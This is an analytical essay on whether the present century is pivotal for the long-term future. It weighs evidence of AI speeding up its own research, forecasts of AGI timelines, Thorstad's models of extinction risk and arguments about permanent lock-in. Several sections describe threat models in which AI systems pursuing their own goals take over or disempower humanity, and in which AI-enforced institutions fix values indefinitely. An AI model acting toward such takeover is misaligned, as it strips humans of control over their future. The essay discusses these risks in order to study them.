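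These tests leave out much of what researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that test tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for a result.

The AI companies publish more direct figures, but they are judging their own products. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year, but this projects six months of data more than a year ahead. OpenAI announced in *Research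 acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI wants a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

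The most useful evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and saw scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

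The main public evidence that AI progress is speeding up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4. That estimate is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

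METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right and the pace has doubled, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity gains don't produce equal gains for the whole company.

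METR has itself found that such impressions can be very wrong. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a trial METR ran in spring 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 of their own tasks, using AI on a random selection of them. AI made them 19% slower, but they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to discount the polls.

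Faster coding also may not speed up research by the same amount. If programming takes up half of a project's time and nothing speeds up the other half, even instant programming would only double the pace. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled how work other than coding can limit the pace of research, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

As METR itself says, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This is a serious weakness in METR's report, because the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than anyone would like. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, and that many of METR's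 conclusions matched his own. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be progressing quickly, but METR took no payment and reached its own conclusions.

Anthropic's official position changed during the same months. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August the company reported that its models had not reached it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier report in May for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told American regulators that it had met the threshold. The day before,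 it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, though it called this assessment uncertain. Nicholas Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based the 10 November decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build.

A doubled pace at one company is far from an intelligence explosion, since good tools can raise the pace once without raising it further. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. METR saw nothing in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about these bottlenecks, and its view of them changed several times during the review. The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be progress that keeps accelerating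 even though computing power and staff grow no faster than before. The speed-up dates only from October 2025, and one year of scores is too little to distinguish a loop from a one-time increase. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the essay with considerable suspicion about his motives.

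### When forecasters expect it

AI timelines give probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level, and they differ partly because forecasters choose different levels. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His early dates come from extending trends such as the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR. AGI could come sooner if AI speeds up its own development, but he says nobody knows how much it will, because nobody has seen what happens when research talent becomes plentiful and computing power does not. It could come later if computing power runs short around 2028, or if today's systems have a flaw hidden by their more obvious limitations.

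In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Experts surveyed that spring by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events, said 2047. But the institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate most AI research long before it was better than nearly all lawyers, therapists and teachers, so someone could accept 2050 on this definition and still expect an intelligence explosion in the 2030s. The institute also says that, judging by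 recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, builds detailed models of the feedback from AI research. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague used an estimate that METR's task lengths double every 4 to 4.5 months. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings at Anthropic as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. Alexander thinks the AI Futures Project has done some of the best work on the question, but says that even its members have little confidence in their answers.

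Paul Christiano's AI timelines have shortened considerably. He helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, his timelines were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, within three years. The two forecasts concern different events, but someone who held the first would probably not have made the second.

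He declined to give a firm number for the three-year claim, because no model or comparable set of past cases could supply one. If companies built AI as fast and easily as they could, he thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip", and he hoped the real chance was much lower. Two months earlier, he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The coin-flip estimate depended on companies building AI that way, and he did not forecast a 50% chance of a takeover by 2029.

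His view of the feedback loop matters more here. In those two months he raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, though he called the data behind this low-confidence. He cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, in which the share of AI's work judged acceptable rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning, the field that produces AI, went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he granted machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. A proof needs no experiments, so mathematics is probably close to the best case for research by AI, and other fields will probably follow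 more slowly.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, think forecasts like these concentrate on the wrong stage of the process. Narayanan said in a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Normal Tech's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that they regard AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. But they disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about how that change comes about and how long it takes.

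On their account, a technology affects society in four stages. Researchers improve the underlying methods, companies turn these into products, early adopters learn to use them, and then organisations and laws adapt. Software engineering has gone furthest through these stages. Language models became useful to programmers only once companies built coding agents around them, and programmers then had to learn that their first way of using the agents did not produce reliable software. The fourth stage takes decades. Narayanan thinks it has not really begun even in software, where firms might eventually write their own programs and software companies as we know them might disappear.

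Narayanan's main example is electricity. Factories once had a single large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners who just replaced it with an electric engine gained little. The benefits came after about 40 years, when owners realised that electricity could deliver power wherever it was needed, and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line. They also had to train, hire and fire people differently, and countries needed new labour laws. A better generator would not have made any of that happen much sooner. Narayanan expects AI to follow the same course, and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

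This is a strong argument about the economy. It explains why AI can do well on tests while most workplaces change slowly, and MacAskill concedes part of it when he predicts that governments will adopt AI much later than private companies. Alexander accepts it too. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them, and he sees only an even chance that it will be under ten years. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs, although AI companies' revenue has so far grown faster than computer companies' revenue did at the same stage.

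The argument about slow adoption is weaker against the feedback loop. AI companies are the first users of their own models, and they can use one model to help build the next without waiting for hospitals or courts to reorganise. Narayanan said in the same talk that AI research was among the first fields to face the question of how to adapt. Slow adoption could therefore delay most of AI's economic effects without delaying the research that makes AI more capable.

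In July 2026, Narayanan conceded that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), makes future impacts look very different from past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. METR's findings about Anthropic, published four months later, don't amount to the discontinuity he described, because they concern progress on tests and not effects on the world. But they make such a discontinuity much harder to treat as a remote possibility.

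If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the coming decades would resemble the industrial revolution in pace as well as in size. People would have more time to see what was happening and adjust. The question about the donor of 1780 would also apply again, because one person has little influence over a change that depends on millions of separate decisions in offices and parliaments.

### What MacAskill changed his mind about

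MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in March 2025 that he had been sceptical for two reasons. He thought it very unlikely that a person who could have lived at any time would live at the crucial one. He also thought that technological progress had been steady for a century and would probably stay that way. He calls this reasoning from the outside view, which means judging a case by broad trends and similar cases. The inside view starts from the causes at work in the particular case.

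MacAskill changed the second part. In early 2020, anyone who took the exponential growth of coronavirus cases seriously could see that ordinary life was about to stop, while someone relying on long-run trends would have expected it to continue. MacAskill has informally compared these two kinds of reasoning since the late 2010s, and he thinks the first, the inside view, did better on the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI. The evidence about AI had also become much better, because by 2025 models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research.

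The track record deserves some caution. MacAskill says he wishes he had kept score formally. Without a list of predictions made in advance, it is hard to know how many confident inside-view forecasts he has forgotten. He credits the successes to certain people in his own community, but they were easiest to pick out after they had been right. He also acknowledges that superforecasters do not share many of his present views.

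None of these reasons addresses the first part. Someone can still think that any given period is very unlikely to be the crucial one, and conclude that the evidence about AI is now strong enough to outweigh this, at least in part. How much evidence that would take depends on how small the starting probability is. In the interview, MacAskill claimed that the next five to ten years would bring an unusually large amount of progress towards AGI compared with any other decade. He did not say that people alive today are the most influential who will ever live.

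His best argument for that narrower claim is that spending on AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. During this growth, developers can multiply their computing power every year. Afterwards, they can increase it only about as fast as the economy grows and hardware improves. The yearly chance of developing AI that can do research is therefore higher before spending reaches its limit as a share of the economy than after. If the limit comes first, forecasters still waiting for such AI in the late 2030s will have reason to push their dates back by more than the time that has passed.

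## Extinction risk and lock-in as reasons why one period could settle the future

Even a period of very fast change is pivotal only if it has permanent effects. MacAskill knows of two worldviews on which our own time could have such effects. According to one, humanity is passing through a short period in which it may destroy itself. According to the other, people will soon invent a technology, most likely advanced AI, that lets those who control it fix civilisation's values for good.

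### Sagan's time of perils

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a history that might repeat on many planets. Life evolves slowly until one species becomes intelligent and discovers that nature obeys laws. It can then save and take lives on a scale never possible before. Some civilisations limit what their members may do and come safely through this "time of perils", while others perish. MacAskill applies the idea to Earth. On his account, the danger began with nuclear weapons, will grow as biologists become able to design new pathogens, and will end within a few centuries, when wisdom has caught up with technology or people have settled other planets.

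In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. AI accounted for most of this, at one in ten, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported. He put climate change at one in a thousand, and all natural hazards together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in ten thousand. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures are neither precise nor completely objective, and are meant to show the right order of magnitude.

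In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reassessed the main existential risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst scenarios and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to lapse within two years, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. The news on pandemics was mixed, since laboratories had produced several Covid vaccines within a year but governments spent little on preparing for anything worse. When he wrote *The Precipice*, the leading AI systems were game-playing agents with no information about human values. Language models were trained on a great deal of text about those values and were not inherently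 agents, though he expected people to build agents out of them, as companies since have. The race to build advanced AI had also spread from a few laboratories to the largest companies in the world.

Forecasters disagree widely about how high such risks are. The economist Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) uses a tournament in which 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts, debated existential risks and then estimated them. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the median expert about 10%. For extinction, Clancy calculates that the experts' estimate of the annual risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. He leans towards the lower figures. Both groups, however, expected engineered pathogens to become more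 dangerous relative to natural ones over the century, which fits the first half of Sagan's story, though the second half, in which the danger passes, is harder to support.

### Living on a single planet

Parfit expected the danger to pass once people had spread to other planets. MacAskill replies that this would remove only a small part of the risk. The chance of a major asteroid collision is about one in a million per century. Astronomers have found every near-Earth asteroid more than ten kilometres wide, and there are several ways to deflect one. Even a hit would probably leave survivors. Many mammals lived through the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Humans are far more numerous than any large wild animal has ever been, live in more varied places, and can store food and build shelters.

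The dangers that make up most of Ord's estimate would also threaten people on other planets. An AI that could defeat everyone on Earth could defeat a colony with little more difficulty. Distance within the solar system would also offer little protection from a totalitarian government, a doomsday cult, or a mistaken moral view that everyone comes to share. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued that settlements around different stars would be safer, because nothing travels faster than light and they would have years of warning. That seems right, but such settlements are many millennia away, so they cannot end the danger within a few centuries.

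MacAskill finds the single-planet argument stronger as a claim about influence than as a claim about survival. Civilisation today is tiny compared with one that fills a galaxy, so a given amount of resources is an unusually large share of the total. Almost anyone can also reach almost anyone else almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star takes four years. He thinks these facts should substantially raise our confidence that the present is influential. But they will remain true for as long as people live mostly in one solar system, so they are evidence for a long influential era rather than for this century in particular.

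### Why high risk is not enough

MacAskill noted that if the danger of extinction never ends, there is little future to save. The philosopher David Thorstad worked out the implications in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and *High risk, low reward* (2023), starting from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

Let each century that humanity survives be worth *v*, and let every century carry the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

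*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

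*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Cutting one century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the permanent risk is high or low. When risk is high there is more of it to remove, but humanity will probably die out soon anyway, so there is less future to save. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, and eliminating it for a century is worth just one extra century, *v*. If the person removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, the reduction is worth less when the permanent risk is high. One point off a risk of 20% is worth 0.05*v*, but one point off a risk of 2% is worth 0.5*v*.

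On these assumptions no century is pivotal, however dangerous it is, because the people of every century face the same choice with the same stakes. The result changes if risk falls after this century to a low level *s*. Surviving is then worth *v*/*s*, and the gain becomes

*f* × *r* × *v*/*s*.

If the risk is 20% this century and one in 10,000 per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000*v*, or 200*v*, where *v* is the value of one century. If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same cut would be worth 0.1*v*. With a century counted as ten billion lives, a career that lowers this century's risk by one part in a billion is worth ten lives if the risk stays constant and 20,000 if it later falls to one in 10,000.

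The danger must also end soon. The table shows the value of the same 10% cut, with risk at 20% for as long as the perils last. The first row comes from the formula above and the others from Thorstad.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
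| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend a great deal on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die even if they survive the first day, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

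Other changes to the model add less to the value of reducing risk. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from today, the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times the present one. Even then, with a permanent risk of 20% per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth only 4.5*v*. If every century is instead worth *v*, but people could cut the risk by 10% in all of them, they would gain five-ninths of *v*.

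Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has *astronomical* value, but in the model it can still be very valuable. A tenth of everything good in a century is an enormous amount, and people now alive have their own reasons not to want to die. However, a longtermist who says that this century matters more than nearly all others has to assume that later centuries will be safer.

### Whether safety will follow

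For later risk to be as low as one in 10,000 per century, people would have to eliminate practically all the danger they create, because Ord estimates that natural hazards alone pose that much risk. Risk is usually thought to be high now because technology has become so destructive, but Thorstad also points out that this reasoning suggests risk will be even higher when technology is more advanced. He examines three reasons to expect risk to fall instead. One is space settlement, which he rejects on much the same grounds as MacAskill.

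Sagan hoped that people would become wiser. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single agent that is still young and may yet acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks the proposal lacks detail. He accepts that a united world would care more about extinction, since each government would consider everyone's safety instead of only its own citizens'. But several countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments consider by no more than twenty. Patience is also limited by politics, because voters may reject a government that cares much more about the distant future than they do.

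The figure of twenty is limited evidence because it measures how much more governments would care, while the model depends on how far the risk would fall. Risk need not fall in proportion to concern. A ban on a weapon may achieve little while one country refuses to sign, then remove nearly all the danger once that country does. Still, Thorstad is right that nobody has described how humanity would become this wise, or why it would happen within a few centuries.

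The third reason comes from a 2020 economics paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner. He modelled a society that divides its workers and researchers between producing consumer goods, which increases existential risk, and improving safety, which reduces it. As people get richer, each further purchase adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. A society that allocates its resources optimally therefore shifts them steadily towards safety. Under a range of assumptions, risk rises, then falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

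Thorstad considers this among the best arguments but has two doubts. First, consumption drives the risk in the model, as it does with climate change, but the risks from engineered pathogens and dangerous AI come from technology. Safety work also relies on technology and sometimes increases risk. For example, a system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it, and Ord himself thinks such research would be a bad idea. Second, the model assumes that societies allocate resources well, but each country gets only a fraction of the benefit from making the world safer and would prefer others to pay, and politicians seek re-election within a few years.

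Clancy offers some evidence that rich countries are moving towards safety. The share of research spending that goes to health has risen, as has the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules since 1970. This supports part of Aschenbrenner's mechanism, but people buy healthcare largely for themselves, so it is much weaker evidence of their willingness to pay for protection that benefits the whole world, and most of all people not yet born.

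The best reply to Thorstad may be that AI could end the time of perils, a possibility he mentions in a footnote but sets aside as too complicated for his paper. Part of the reason is that some dangers arise only once. If people build superintelligent AI and it does what they want, that danger may be largely over. But removing the danger from AI isn't enough. Ord's other risks come to about one in fifteen, and if they continued forever at that level, a 10% cut in this century's total risk would be worth only a quarter of *v*. The AI would also have to protect people against everything else, perhaps by watching for anyone who tries to build a weapon of mass destruction. A power able to do that indefinitely would have to be extremely stable. The most plausible route to lasting safety is therefore a kind of lock-in, which could preserve a bad future.

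Another reply is that longtermists do not need to be confident that later centuries will be safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that risk will stay at 20% per century forever and a 10% chance that it will fall to one in 10,000 per century after this one. The expected gain from the 10% cut is then about 20*v*, nearly all of it from the case in which risk falls. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that, given how little we know, it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If humanity has even a 10% chance of lasting that long if it survives this century, the same cut is worth at least 20,000*v*.

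Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against reasoning about cumulative risk over a long future without looking at the risk in each period. A billion years is ten million centuries. For an even chance of surviving them all, the average risk must stay below about one in 14 million per century, which is lower than MacAskill's estimate for a major asteroid collision alone. A 10% chance of lasting a billion years sounds much less modest when expressed as risk per century. Both framings are legitimate, but they lead to conflicting intuitions. A reasonable person could give later safety a probability of 1% or 30%. The case for this century survives at either figure, but Thorstad shows how much it depends on reaching a safe future, which nobody has explained how to do.

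Extinction may also be less final than the model assumes. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. If none did, he sees roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If these replacements would be as good as humanity, his figures make preventing extinction worth perhaps 75% less than it seems. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably also build a civilisation. The AI risk that makes up most of Ord's one in six is therefore more about who will control the future than about whether anyone will be there.

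### How AI could make a regime permanent

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known source for the idea that one invention could settle who controls the future. MacAskill attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky the view that the intelligence explosion happens within a single AI, which becomes more intelligent than all of humanity combined in perhaps days or weeks. Bostrom thinks the first such system might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, in which case its goals would determine how the resources of the accessible universe are used. Human values would then determine the future only if the system's makers had succeeded in giving it those values.

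This version depends on one system leaving every rival behind very quickly. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is far short of that, and several companies are still close competitors. But lock-in does not require such a leap. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman assume only an AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular human. They argue that such AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They make no claim about how likely people are to do this.

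MacAskill gives the example of a dominant country that wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, and ensures that every military and police robot will obey that AI. It stores copies of the AI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. The working versions might interpret the constitution differently as they learn new things, so the government reloads the original from time to time to check them. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to tell the Supreme Court what they meant.

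Governments have always needed people to carry out their laws and commands. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can take bribes, but a force of loyal machines would not get tired or change sides. Written instructions can survive for centuries, but the people who understood them die, and later readers disagree about what they mean. Copying an AI that understood the instructions would preserve their meaning as well as their wording, and digital error correction could keep the copy exact for millions of years.

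Advanced AI would also remove the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely. He could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, none of which would have died. Even mortal rulers could choose the preferences of their digital successors and, with enough progress in biology, those of their own children. A regime would not need to watch subjects who had been designed to approve of it. People might also alter themselves. For example, a religious believer might choose to become incapable of doubt.

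Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider how values might change while everything else stays in place. Humans seem to hold their values as a loose collection of habits and intuitions, which experience can shift. If AI is similar, a system that has run for centuries may no longer pursue its makers' goals. An institution could guard against this by using freshly reset copies for important decisions, and by polling many copies with slightly different experience and following the majority. A very cautious institution could halt philosophy, or even technological progress, so that the AI never faced a situation its original values could not handle.

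An AI-run civilisation with uncontested military and economic power could also survive most natural disasters. The largest disasters would threaten the whole planet mainly by filling the sky with dust for a few years, and machines with other sources of energy would not need sunlight. The three authors can think of few outside threats that would stop such a civilisation, mainly more powerful aliens and usable energy eventually running out.

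In the broad sense used here, a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was really uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. Extinction is one example. A locked-in feature can still change. If one superpower wins permanent control, its government may change many times, yet the future may always differ from what it would have been under a rival. For this reason, MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" in his essay. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance (the spread of possible outcomes) in how good the future will be, and he attributes most of that third to causes other than extinction and AI takeover.

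### Objections to lock-in

Rulers have long tried to make their values permanent, and most have failed. MacAskill's examples include Mary I, who had English Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Within a few years of her death, her successor Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass and was executing Catholics. Destroying a rival creed has sometimes worked better. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 nothing was left of their religion in Europe.

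MacAskill answers that a history of constant change doesn't mean change will go on forever, since the ball on a roulette wheel also moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that past change is compatible with a later stop. To judge whether a stop is coming, we have to ask whether AI could remove the causes that made earlier regimes fall, such as ageing rulers, disloyal subjects, foreign armies and new inventions. AI could plausibly remove any one of these. But a regime lasts only if all of them disappear together, along with any that nobody has thought of, and "millions of years" is a very strong claim to make about machines that do not exist. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have made a good case that permanence would be possible, but they have not shown that it would be easy.

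Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI a goal and be sure that it has adopted it. The three authors acknowledge this, and argue that if developers keep building more capable systems without solving the problem, the probable result is rule by AI with the wrong goals rather than a return to ordinary politics. That would be a permanent loss for humans, but the future might still not be settled, since AI systems with different and shifting goals could compete for a long time.

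Competition is a problem for human-made lock-in too. An institution that stops research to protect its values will fall behind rivals that carry on, so only one that already dominates the world can use this method. MacAskill thinks such dominance is fairly likely, because a small lead could quickly become decisive during an intelligence explosion. If there is no single winner, he suggests that defence might become so much easier than attack that every power keeps what it has. Castles and trenches once gave defenders the advantage, but attackers eventually overcame both. He thinks the advantage might last for star systems, and that people could begin claiming them surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. Minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small probes to every star in the galaxy. In 2020 he thought people might stay mainly on Earth for tens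 of thousands of years, and his new expectation depends on his forecast for AI.

The future might also depend less on who wins than these arguments imply. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that most people might reach similar views about what is good if they had long enough to think, and that almost nobody might choose to create an institution whose goals they could never revise. MacAskill is less hopeful about the second point. He describes a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which a ruler uses ten secure years in power to secure twenty more, then uses those twenty to secure forty, without ever deciding to rule forever. Each extension will look reasonable to someone who fears what rivals would do, and a convinced democrat could be as reluctant as a dictator to risk a fascist successor.

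If temporary power can grow into permanent power, the decisive step may come well before the technology that completes it. People today could therefore matter even if advanced AI is decades away. But the decisive step could also have been taken long ago, which makes it harder to single out the present as pivotal. MacAskill suggests that the American founders of 1787 might turn out to have shaped the far future, if the United States leads in superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on their liberal principles.

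The decisive moment may just as well lie ahead. If it takes two more centuries to build AI that can enforce a constitution, people living then will have most of the choice. MacAskill's estimate leaves about two-thirds of the variance unresolved after 2100, and some later century could resolve more of it than ours. A century that settles a third of a very long future is still extraordinarily pivotal, but not necessarily the most pivotal. The extinction model gives a similar result. If the perils last two centuries, a 10% cut in the second century's risk is worth almost exactly as much, as seen from today, as a 10% cut in the first's.

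### What people alive now could change

In the model, the gain is proportional to *f*, the fraction of the risk that someone can remove. Ord's review gives some reason to think this fraction is above zero. He distinguishes cases in which people lowered a risk from cases in which they discovered that it had been lower all along. The narrower estimates of how the climate responds to emissions were a discovery, but emissions fell below the worst projections partly because people acted. For pandemics, he points to ventilation, germ-killing ultraviolet light, and genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown virus in waste water. These would work against many pathogens and are hard to turn into weapons. Christiano's estimates for an AI takeover depended on how companies choose to build AI, so he does not regard the outcome as fixed, though an individual may or may not be able to affect those choices.

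Anyone trying to influence what gets locked in needs to know which outcome is better as well as how to bring it about. Nearly everyone agrees that avoiding extinction would be good. It is much less obvious which constitution an AI should enforce, how to divide up the stars, or whether digital minds should have a vote, and successfully locking in the wrong answer would be a disaster. One cautious response is to keep options open, for instance by preventing any small group from seizing power. This avoids choosing the final values now, though it still rests on a judgement that open societies tend to reach better ones.

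In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill writes that the case for this work depends on how compelling the concrete actions are, and he describes those he lists as only potential actions at this stage. Topics in his *Better Futures* series include the values given to AI, the rights of AI systems, the governance of space, and better methods of collective decision-making. An outside reader, in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, found the arguments surprisingly robust and expected the proposals to help on average if this century does have such lasting effects, but thought that many of them might achieve nothing. So the possibility of lock-in is currently a stronger reason to think the period is pivotal than to think anyone living in it is influential.

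## The argument that such a claim is almost certainly false

MacAskill contends that even compelling-looking arguments, such as those from extinction risk and lock-in, could hardly make it likely that we are among the most influential people ever, because that claim starts from such a tiny probability. His base-rate argument has three premises. The first is that the claim has an extremely low prior, meaning its probability before anyone considers the specific evidence. The second is that it is "fishy", because people who reason badly could easily reach the same conclusion. The third is that the evidence for it is far too weak to overcome these problems.

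### A random member of everyone who will ever live

The first premise relies on Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason, before considering any evidence about your own position, as if you were a random member of everyone who ever lives in your world. If *m* of *n* people have some property, your prior for having it is *m*/*n*. For example, if you know only that you live in Scotland, your prior for being one of the hundred funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million.

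MacAskill then estimates how many people there will be. If humanity settles a thousandth of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, and each settlement is as populous and long-lived as a modest future on Earth, there will be a trillion trillion people. The chance of being among the million most influential is then 10⁶/10²⁴, or one in a million trillion, which he compares to dealing three royal flushes in a row. He doesn't think the exact population matters as long as it is enormous. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in a hundred million, about the same as winning a lottery.

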